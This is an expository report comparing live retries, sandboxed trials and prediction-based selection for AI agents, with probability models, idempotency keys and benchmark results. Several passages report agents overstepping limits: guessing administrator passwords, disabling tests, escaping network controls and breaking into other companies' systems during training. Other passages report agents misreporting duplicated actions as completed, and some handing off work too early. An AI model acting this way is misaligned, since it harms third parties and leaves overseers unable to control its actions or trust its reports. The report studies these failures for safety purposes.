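# Retrying actions in live environments versus selecting among simulated or predicted outcomes

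## Three ways of searching for an action that works

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software, such as editing files, filling in web forms, changing database records or sending messages. Agents often fail on the first try, so their designers give them a way to search for an action that works. In live retry, the agent acts for real and, if that fails, acts again. In trial in a copy, it tries candidate actions in a duplicate of the environment and carries over one that worked. In selection by prediction, it forecasts what each candidate would do, without running any of them first, and performs only the one with the best forecast.

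These methods differ in the effects a bad candidate leaves behind. A chatbot can correct a factual error in its next message, but an agent may already have deleted a record, sent a message or made a payment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, lists these among the actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. Selecting by prediction means the rejected candidates never run, but whether that is safer depends on how good the forecasts are. A more theoretical question is whether an agent that picks actions by their predicted outcomes is any less of an optimizer than one that keeps trying until it gets the outcome. This matters to people who hope to keep powerful AI safe by using it only as a predictor or a tool.

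### The agent loop

Researchers usually model an agent as acting in a loop. At step t the environment is in a state z_t, which for a company's customer system would include the contents of every table and the mail queue. The agent sees only part of this state, as an observation o_t such as a web page, an error message or the rows returned by a query. It picks an action a_t based on the history (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), the state changes, and a new observation arrives. The rule that turns histories into actions is the policy. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. In its setting, the reward comes only at the end of a run and is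 1 if the task was solved and 0 if not.

The state is hidden, so an agent can be wrong about what its own last action did. Acting also changes the state in place, so a second try starts from the state the first one left.

In this report, an *attempt* is one try at a task or a step of it, whether a single action or a sequence. The *live environment* is the real system, where effects persist and can affect other people. A *side effect* is a change in the live environment that the task did not ask for, including anything failed attempts leave behind. An *irreversible* action is one whose effects nobody can fully undo without unreasonable expense or effort.

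Suppose an agent must activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome email, a task lightly adapted from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026). The agent calls the mail service, the connection times out, and the error message looks the same whether or not the email went out. The customer may get two emails if the agent sends again, or none if it doesn't. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) is an evaluation built entirely around this dilemma.

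### Two questions that separate the methods

Does the agent execute a candidate before choosing it? And if it does, where do the failures land?

Under live retry, the agent executes its candidate actions in the live environment, so failures happen there too. It sets the account's status, calls the mail service, reads the error, changes something and calls again. It "chooses" an action only in the sense that it stops when one works, after it has already executed the earlier ones.

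Trial in a copy also executes the candidates, but in a *resettable copy*, a duplicate of the environment that the agent can return to an earlier state or throw away. The copy normally sits inside a *sandbox*, an isolated place to run things without affecting anything outside it. For the welcome email, an engineer might clone the customer table and replace the mail service with a dummy that writes outgoing messages to a folder. The agent runs three scripts, resetting the copy between runs, and looks for one that leaves the account active and a single message in the folder. Then it runs that script on the real system. When the product is a file, such as a patch to a program, the agent can use the same file it tested. But an email sent to the dummy service never reaches the customer, so the agent has to perform the action again and rely on the live system behaving as the copy did.

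An agent that selects by prediction chooses a script before executing anything. It drafts several scripts and checks them with a *verifier*, a program or model that judges an action or its result, or a *world model*, which predicts how the environment would respond to an action. A script that calls the mail service repeatedly until it gets a reply should score badly, because the predicted outcome includes a second email. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives an example from online shopping, in which a web agent about to click "Purchase" first predicts the page that would follow and revises its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge.

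Published systems do not always fit into just one of these categories. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, compare three kinds of web agent: one that takes whatever action looks best at the moment, one that searches a tree of real page visits and backtracks, and one that simulates outcomes before it clicks. Their tree search could fall under either of the methods that execute first. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, it is a trial in a copy, because it backtracks by resetting the sandbox and replaying its steps. On a real shop's website, the same algorithm would be exploring live and could not take back an order. Gu and colleagues did not test it on real websites, where such a reset is not feasible.

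A scoring model can likewise serve two methods. Zainullina and colleagues trained a critic, a model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. In their one-step lookahead, which is selection by prediction, the agent proposes several next actions, the critic scores them, and only the top one runs. In trajectory selection, the agent completes several whole runs and the critic picks one. Because every candidate runs before the choice, this is a trial in a copy, but the choice relies on an estimate instead of a known result. A single agent can also mix methods. For example, it can use a forecast to pick each click and pick again when a click fails, which adds live retrying.

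### Skinner, Popper and the missile

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) arranges minds in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, occupy one floor. They try actions one by one until one succeeds, and they repeat what brought a reward. This works well unless an early error kills the animal. Popperian creatures, one floor up, reject bad options internally before risking any in the world. Dennett names them after Karl Popper, who said that such foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

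Live retry roughly matches the Skinnerian way of searching, and selection by prediction roughly matches the Popperian. The Skinnerian match is looser. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points out that Skinnerian learning has to change an animal's lasting dispositions, whereas an agent that retries may have only the failed attempts in its history and may start the next task having learned nothing from them.

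Dennett argues that preselection on the Popperian floor has to come from an inner environment that holds a lot of information about the outer one, or it would not be worth having. He also warns against thinking of the inner environment as a replica, in which a little stove in the head would be hot enough to burn a little finger. That warning doesn't apply to software, because engineers can copy a customer database exactly, and often do. An agent that can try actions in such a copy has an option that animals lack, and Dennett's tower has no separate floor for it.

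Dennett sometimes counts a creature as Popperian if it merely uses information to filter which behaviours it tries. Godfrey-Smith objects that simple association between stimuli would then be enough, and argues that a real Popperian needs something inside it that assesses consequences. The same distinction applies to agents. A rule that blocks any script containing two calls to the mail service filters scripts without predicting what they will do, while a verifier that estimates how many emails the customer will receive assesses consequences. Either may keep a bad script from running, but only the verifier makes the agent's choice depend on a predicted outcome, which is what matters when asking whether the agent is optimizing.

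Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws a different distinction. A selection process, such as a numerical search algorithm, can generate any option and get feedback on it. Evaluating one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A control process gets only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which must use sensor readings to steer as it flies, and every decision matters. *Control vs Selection*, a short follow-up by another writer, uses the example of building a house. One can compare blueprints and build the best, or start building and make changes along the way.

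Demski's treatment of the multi-armed bandit suggests that live retry is control rather than selection, even though it goes through several options. In that problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines stay the same from one pull to the next, but Demski classes the problem as control because the gambler actually receives every result. An agent retrying live is worse off than the gambler because its attempts can permanently change the environment. For example, once the customer has two welcome emails, no later attempt can undo the second. In a resettable copy, failures do little besides provide information, so the problem becomes selection.

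Selection by prediction combines selection and control, which Demski illustrates with chess programs. A chess program searches through many moves and then plays one. The internal search is selection, and it can be no better than the program's model of the game. Seen from outside, the program is a controller, and what counts is the true result of the move it plays. Demski does not fully settle whether selection and control are two kinds of thing or two ways of analysing one thing. In the comments, a co-author of the paper on learned optimizers that prompted the essay favours the second view, and would like a definition based purely on behaviour, because behaviour is what causes harm. The co-author adds that the paper's team had not managed to find one.

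### A model with three outcomes

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the choice of method could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, fails harmlessly with probability f = 0.4, and does harm with probability d = 0.1. Success means the account is active and exactly one email was sent. A harmless failure might be a call that the server rejects as malformed, and harm might be a second email or an email to the wrong person. Attempts are independent, and the search stops at the first success or harm.

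Live retry gets as far as attempt number i only if the i − 1 attempts before it all failed harmlessly, which has probability f^(i−1). Adding up over k attempts:

P(success) = p(1 + f + … + f^(k−1)) = p(1 − f^k)/(1 − f)

P(harm) = d(1 − f^k)/(1 − f)

With one try, the probability of success is 0.50 and the probability of harm is 0.10. With three tries they are 0.78 and 0.156, and with no limit on tries they approach 0.833 and 0.167. Success remains five times as likely as harm for any number of tries k, because retrying only turns harmless failures into successes and harms in that same ratio. So in this model, if the first try is worth its risk, every later try is too, and there is no reason to stop after a harmless failure.

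The agent can instead draw candidates without running them until a verifier accepts one, and then run that one. If the verifier accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of each bad kind, then 45% of all candidates drawn are good and pass, 8% are harmless duds that pass, and 2% are harmful and pass, for a total of 55%. The action that runs succeeds with probability 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and does harm with probability 0.02/0.55 = 0.036. Drawing more candidates does not change either figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about code checked by unit tests: resampling cannot lower the rate at which a verifier passes wrong answers, so accuracy has a ceiling whatever the computing budget.

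Most agents can draw only a limited number of candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability of success with N candidates, (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted by the verifier, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts it, correct or not. (Iyengar's agent picks at random among the accepted candidates, but taking the first accepted one gives the same probability of success here.) With three candidates, the probability of success is 0.74 and harm is 0.033. Three live tries raise the probability of success slightly, to 0.78, but harm is almost five times as high.

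That comparison favors the verifier by assuming that it rejects harmful candidates as often as harmless duds. Suppose instead that it accepts 90% of the harmful ones, the same as for good ones. This is plausible, since a script that can send the email twice may read almost exactly like one that sends it once. Now 62% of candidates pass, success falls to 0.45/0.62 = 0.73, and harm rises to 0.09/0.62 = 0.145. Acting once on the first candidate, without a verifier, would have done harm only 10% of the time. The filter removes most of the duds but keeps most of the harmful candidates, so the harmful ones make up a larger share of what is left. In general, a filter causes harm more often than a single unfiltered act whenever it accepts harmful candidates at a higher rate than candidates overall. With these numbers, the break-even point is an acceptance rate of about 59% for harmful candidates.

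The ratio of successes to harms is also five to one again, as it was with live retry, because retrying without limit is equivalent to using a filter that rejects every harmless failure but does not separate successes from harms.

In the last case, the agent has three trials in a perfect copy of the live system and an *oracle*, an idealized verifier that always correctly identifies whether an attempt succeeded. At least one of three attempts works with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The agent repeats a successful attempt on the live system, or does nothing if none worked, so it never causes harm there. The success rate is higher than the 0.78 of live retry because the agent can reset the copy after a harmful attempt and keep searching, whereas a harmful attempt on the live system ends the search.

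| Method | Success | Harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One live act | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Up to three live tries | 0.78 | 0.156 | 0.064 |
| Unlimited live tries | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Resample until accepted, act once (verifier passes 20% of harmful candidates) | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Resample until accepted, act once (verifier passes 90% of harmful candidates) | 0.73 | 0.145 | 0.13 |
| Up to three trials in a perfect copy, with an oracle | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 |

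### How real systems break the assumptions

Independence is probably the least realistic of them. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect: on any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over many problems shrinks only as a power law.

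When accounts differ in difficulty, live retry both succeeds less often and does more harm. If half of the accounts are easy (success 0.9, harmless failure 0.1, no harm) and half are hard (success 0.1, harmless failure 0.7, harm 0.2), the model's averages stay the same, but three live tries succeed with probability 0.61 instead of 0.78 and do harm with probability 0.22 instead of 0.156. An agent that has failed twice is almost certainly facing a hard account, and its third try is more likely to do harm (0.20) than to succeed (0.12), which is a reason to stop that the simple model lacked. Stroebl and colleagues found something similar in code generation. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computation was free, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the ones on which wrong answers pass the tests. The other methods also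 do worse with this mix of accounts. The stricter verifier gives 0.65 success and 0.074 harm, and three trials in the perfect copy succeed 64% of the time, though still without harm.

The model also assumes that the search stops when harm occurs, which requires somebody to notice the harm. Suppose the agent mistakes harm for an ordinary failure and keeps trying, and that a later try can still meet the visible goal. Three live tries would then appear to succeed with probability 0.875, but in about one in nine of those successes an earlier try would have caused harm. The perfect copy with an oracle also succeeds with probability 0.875, so the success rate alone could not distinguish the two.

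Something like this happened in Mansoor and colleagues' welcome-message experiment, which used simulated tools and injected faults, with 25 runs at each fault level. An agent that just retried after errors completed the task in 92%, 84% and 64% of runs as faults grew more frequent, and it produced duplicate side effects in 20%, 44% and 72%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 at every level, so some runs must have counted as successes despite a duplicate. At the highest level, this was true of at least 36% of all runs. The paper's stated success condition for this task checks the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

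An agent can also achieve its goal and cause harm in the same run without retrying anything, which the three-outcome model does not cover. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs. In 15.2% of all runs, they changed something the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request concerned one. Among runs that met the goal, the share was 12.8%. That last figure depends heavily on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should have asked the user and had no goal condition to fail. Without those tasks it drops to 4.1%, which is still a fair number of unwanted changes for an agent that handles requests all day. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long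 computer tasks, found that agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 pursued visible completion without monitoring their side effects. One agent noticed that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio.

If the copy differs from the live system, the wrong candidate can pass the test. For example, if the dummy mail service always answers at once, no trial will hit a timeout, and a script that sends twice after a timeout will pass every time. Some environments are also *non-serializable*, which means nobody can save and restore their state at an arbitrary moment, so there may be no usable copy. A supposed copy may also be connected to the outside world. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises.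 The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the attempts reached real systems.

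## Retrying in the live environment

When an agent retries in a live environment, it acts, reads the response, works out what went wrong and acts again. Suppose it tries to activate the customer's account and gets an error. If the error is that "activ" is not a valid status, the agent corrects the spelling and resends the update. If the error is a timeout, there is nothing to correct, and the agent has to decide whether to send the same update again. It stops when the account looks active, when it reaches its step limit, or when it hands the problem to a person.

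The misspelled status is a real failure because the server rejected the update and nothing changed. The agent needs to do something different, and the main risk is that the new action causes harm. After a timeout, as with the welcome email, the agent may need to repeat the action or do nothing, and the main risk is performing the action twice. Mansoor and colleagues point out that methods for self-correcting agents help when the agent chose the wrong action. Retrying a correct action that has already worked only duplicates it.

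*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the best known of those methods, had a language model attempt a task, judged the attempt, and then had the model write a short note on its mistake to read before the next attempt. It was tested on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household simulations with tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. With the notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. Without them, it stopped improving after six or seven trials. But in both conditions the agent had help that live agents lack, because the experimenters reset the simulated house before every new trial, so a tomato left in the wrong place went back to where it started. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a failed attempt, but not that it can cope with the changes that attempt made to its environment. This is closer to trying actions in a copy of the environment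 than to retrying in a live one. ALFWorld also signals reliably when a task is complete, which many live tools do not.

### Errors that hide a success

Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call by four things: the action a, the response r, and the true state of the system before and after, S and S′. They call a tool *atomic* if the response always matches the change from S to S′. Most agent software assumes that tools are atomic. In a real system, though, the server changes its database first and a reply then crosses the network, and the reply can get lost or describe only part of what happened. They list four ways for this to go wrong:

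- Timeout after dispatch: the server has received the request and may have carried it out, but the agent's software stops waiting before the reply arrives.
- Delayed visibility: the email has gone out, but the Sent folder takes two minutes to show it, so an agent that looks straight away finds nothing.
- Partial success: the server creates the invoice but leaves out the amount, and may still return a success code.
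- Stale conflict: somebody else changes the customer's record after the agent reads it, and the server rejects the agent's update because it rests on the old version.

A stale conflict is a real failure, and the agent has to reread the record before acting. The other three can mislead the agent about what it has already done. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) adds two more cases. In a *late commit*, the request is still on its way when the agent checks, and takes effect afterwards. In a *redelivery*, the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees no error.

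In distributed systems, the standard way to keep a retry from repeating an action is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the original result and does nothing more. Payment companies have offered such keys for years.

Liu and colleagues use keys in a rule for when an agent may retry. They consider every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. A retry is justified if a valid key guarantees that repeating the operation will have no further effect, or if the first attempt has ended without any effect in every one of those situations. Say the agent's request to send the welcome email timed out, and a quick search of the Sent folder found nothing. Three situations are still possible, and the number of emails the customer ends up with depends on what the agent does next:

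| Agent's choice | First attempt failed | First attempt still in progress | Email sent but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Resending without the original key works if the first attempt failed. Liu and colleagues still count it as unjustified, because the agent could not tell that the first attempt had failed.

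The rule is stricter than some tasks need because it ignores how much harm a duplicate or an omission would do. Let q be the probability that the first attempt has taken effect or will do so, D the harm from a duplicate, and M the harm from leaving the task undone. Resending without a key is worthwhile if qD < (1 − q)M. If the three situations in the table are equally likely, q is 2/3, and resending makes sense only when a duplicate does less than half as much harm as an omission. That may well be true of a welcome email but is unlikely for a large payment.

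### Checking before retrying

When the server does not accept keys, the agent can still check what happened. Mansoor and colleagues do this with a *postcondition*, a test that returns true only if all the intended effects are in place. For the invoice task, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A test for the row alone would pass an invoice with no amount. The test can return true, false or unknown. It only reads data, so the agent can safely repeat it. But somebody has to write a postcondition for each kind of task, because the tool call alone does not show what the user wanted.

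Their *verify-before-retry* procedure combines checks and keys in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. The wrapper sends the request with a key and passes on any reply that is a clear success or a clear failure. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and runs the check. If the check returns true, the action worked, so the wrapper reports success without resending the request. If it returns false, the wrapper resends the request with the same key. If the result is unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again.

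The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to an interval. But if the model issues a fresh call and has reworded the email even slightly, the key changes and the server treats the call as a new request.

The welcome-message experiment described earlier was part of Mansoor and colleagues' test of this wrapper. They compared the wrapper with retrying alone on account activation and the invoice task, in 300 simulated runs. At the highest of the three fault levels, the probability was 35% for timeouts, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for conflicts. They used the same sequence of faults for both methods.

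| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, with wrapper | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activation, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activation, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

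Duplicates fall sharply in every setting, though the paper slightly overstates the result by calling it significant in all of them. Its p-values for account activation are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.062 at the medium level. The gain in success is significant only for account activation at the high fault level.

A more serious limitation is that the baseline model was prompted to retry failed calls directly, without checking anything or using keys. The experiment therefore measures how much worse blind retrying is than careful retrying, and provides little evidence of how much the wrapper would help an agent that is already careful. It also used one small model (Gemini Flash-Lite), two tasks and checks written by hand for those tasks. Even with the wrapper, one run in five at the highest fault level produced a duplicate. The keys should have prevented that, so presumably the simulated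 services ignored some keys or the model issued fresh calls that got new keys.

A separate run compared three versions of the agent on account activation at the medium fault level. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time and produced duplicates 42% of the time. Checking and then retrying if necessary gave 72% success and 28% duplicates. Checking and never retrying did at least as well, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues attribute this to the added chance of a duplicate or a new fault with each retry. Another probable reason is that their simulated timeouts happen after the request has reached the server, so many actions that return an error have already worked, and retrying them gains little. If most timed-out requests never reached the server, an agent that never retried would leave much more undone.

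(The success and duplicate rates in this comparison add up to 100% for every version, which suggests that, unlike the main experiment, it counted any run with a duplicate as a failure.)

### When checking is not enough

Li's study is much larger, with 25,930 runs, nine models and six simulated services, and it gives a better idea of how current agents behave. Each task ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs where the action had worked but the reply was lost. They usually checked before resending, even without a wrapper. Li also tried a wrapper modelled on Mansoor and colleagues' design, which made almost no difference to the strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 did everything exactly once in 77% of faulty runs with or without it. A weaker model, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash,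 improved from 59% to 62% with the wrapper.

The strong models did far worse with faults that an immediate check cannot reveal. They produced duplicates in 56% of runs with a late commit and 74% of runs with a redelivery. After a late commit, 123 agents waited at least a minute before sending the email again, and all of them still caused a duplicate. In Li's simulator, a late request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, and the Sent folder runs 120 seconds behind, so the email becomes visible only after 210 seconds. An agent that reads the documentation, waits the stated 120 seconds and looks again will find an empty folder.

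Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this. Take a policy that always finishes the task within some time T if the original request was lost. In that case, it must send the request again before T. Suppose instead that the original was slow and takes effect after a delay longer than T + λ, where λ is how far the service's records lag behind. Until T, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again and both take effect.

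If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long, plus the lag, and then check. With Li's fixed 90-second delay, a wrapper that assumed a maximum of 120 seconds achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs. But few services publish such a limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a wrapper that assumed a maximum of one hour succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When a wrapper attached a key to every action, the success rate was 94% and the average run took a minute and a half.

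Keys work because the order and timing of the requests do not matter. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, and changed nothing else, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original key.

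*UndoBench* (2026) supports this. When only some of the simulated services recognised repeated requests, its agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered from lost replies in 33% of the trials that were otherwise within their abilities. When all the services did, the agents recovered in 97%, and none of the 960 runs produced a duplicate. So whoever runs the service may have to make the biggest improvement, and an agent's developer often has no say in that. In Li's original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li thinks many real services are worse.

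Having a valid key does not guarantee that a model will use it. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt gave the model the correct key and the rules for using it, then mentioned a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. Two larger models in the same family got all 40 decisions right under either label. Still, an agent could easily encounter an unrelated key in a log or a retrieved example.

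Some safeguards made things worse. Many software libraries automatically repeat a request that times out, without the model seeing the error. When Li added this behaviour, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. A more careful wrapper, which told the model that it would check before any retry, also backfired on GPT-6 Sol. After late commits, the model asked a human for help in 3% of runs instead of 12% and relied on the wrapper's check, which could not detect requests in transit. The model's duplicate rate for these faults rose from 50% to 71%.

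Agents also duplicated actions less often when they could not look up the results. In those cases they mostly asked the simulated human operator, and 13% of runs with a fault ended in a duplicate, compared with about 30% when they could look up the results. This comparison depends on an operator who always answers truthfully within 15 minutes, which a real company may not have.

A user also cannot rely on the agent's final report to reveal the problem. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents caused a duplicate, they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain.

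### Trying something else

After a real failure, the agent needs a different approach, which keys and checks do not help it find. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured how much a retry helps when the agent has picked the wrong tool. Their agent chose from a shortlist of ten tools drawn from a pool of about 300, after another model had added decoys with reassuring labels such as "[official]" and "v2". From about 1,000 trials, they computed a 95% confidence upper bound on the agent's chance of choosing a suitable tool.

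Without a retry, the bound was 0.50. One plain retry raised it to 0.57, and one retry with the failed tool removed raised it to 0.63. Two retries, with the result of each failed call added to the prompt, raised it to 0.70. If each try had an independent 50% chance, a single retry would have raised success to 75%. The plain retry gained only 7 points, probably because the model tends to pick the same decoy again. Removing the failed tool or adding the failed result to the prompt helps because it makes the next attempt different from the last. The selector in this test was Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

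Yeon and colleagues count these gains only on tasks where a wrong choice does no damage. A trial of such a task succeeds if the agent eventually finds a suitable tool and takes no unsafe action along the way. On tasks where a wrong call could expose private data or destroy something, the trial fails at the first wrong call, whatever the agent does next.

The search for a different approach can also go on too long. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took software bugs that an agent could normally fix and added obstacles, some of which only a person could remove. In one case, the source code was read-only and the agent had no permission to change that. The researchers defined in advance what evidence would be enough for the agent to stop. For the read-only code, a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions was enough. The agents had up to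 80 steps and could end a run at any time and mark the work as unverified.

Across eight models, the agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, on average by about step 8. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs continued until they ran out of steps. Some agents tried to guess administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disable the tests their repair was supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash did something like this in 18% of runs, while three other models did so in 3% to 4%.

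All of the unsafe requests came after the agent had sufficient evidence. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents turn to unsafe workarounds once ordinary fixes have failed. That seems plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Most of the agents' actions came after that point, since they had sufficient evidence by about step 8 and runs continued for dozens of steps. The experiment with an escalation tool, described below, is better evidence because it changed how long the agents persisted.

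### Persistence that damaged live systems

These experiments took place in isolated containers. In 2026, agents at OpenAI persisted in a similar way and damaged systems that other people were using, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

In the first episode, on May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and eventually attacked an internal server that supplied software packages to many agents. The attack failed but left a file on the server. By late May, other agents had reached the internet through the same server.

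In late June, agents gained administrator control of a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on June 27 and traced it to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents kept up heavy activity until the server went down on July 4. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the route the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7. Within two days, an agent that the network controls had blocked found another way out. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them solve their test problems. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the break-in the next day.

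Repeated attempts clearly played a part, since agents kept going after they were blocked and the server failed under sustained use. OpenAI calls the behaviour a by-product of trying to solve the tests, and one lesson in its report is headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". The July break-in also had other causes. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and they shared credentials and techniques through the package server. The spreadsheet task is a clearer example of the effect of persistence, because nothing about it called for an attack, although the damage there was slight.

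Chen and colleagues attribute incidents like this one to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Their experiment does not test that explanation, because it compares finished models without varying their training. It does show that agents stop sooner when they have an acceptable way to do so. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human, along with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up all 80 steps fell from 34% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after sufficient evidence fell from 39 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

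The tool did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only about a fifth of the runs where it was needed. In a separate test on other tasks, a simple monitor that showed this model its previously encountered errors again raised its rate of handoffs from 16% to 43%. A script then removed the obstacle after each handoff, and the share of bugs the model fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Making it easier to stop also led some agents to stop too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a problem that would have cleared after two failed calls, and none of those bugs got fixed. In nearly all handoffs, the agent named the obstacle and the help required, but in 36% it gave an incomplete account of what it had already changed or tested. On a live system, the person taking over would need that information to find and repair anything the failed attempts had left behind.

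## Counting success over many attempts: pass@k and execution feedback

Researchers usually measure the value of extra attempts with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The measure comes from code generation, where a failed program can simply be discarded. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. The test used HumanEval, a new set of 164 short programming problems with about eight tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

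If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p in advance, though. Running exactly k attempts per problem and checking whether any succeeded gives a noisy answer, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues ran n = 200 attempts, counted the c successes and computed

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With 10 runs and 3 successes, there are 252 groups of five, of which 21 consist entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

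Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, which would give 0.83 here, underestimates pass@k on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimates of p raise the result less than underestimates lower it. If p is really 0.3 and there are only five runs, the substitution averages 0.69, while the estimator above averages exactly the true value, 0.83.

A company whose agent serves customers may care more about whether the agent succeeds every time than whether it succeeds at least once. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts this is p^k, and the matching estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k). GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only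 about 25%.

Even 25% is far more than the 2% that 0.61^8 would give. The model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Differences in difficulty between tasks raise pass^k above what the average success rate suggests and lower pass@k below it, as with the MATH problems described earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, attempts are independent, and it may make up to five.

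| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.7^5 | 0.83 |
| pass^5 | 0.3^5 | 0.002 |
| Average failed attempts if the agent stops at its first success | 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7^5 | 1.94 |

The last row adds up the chances that the first attempt fails, that the first two fail, and so on up to all five.

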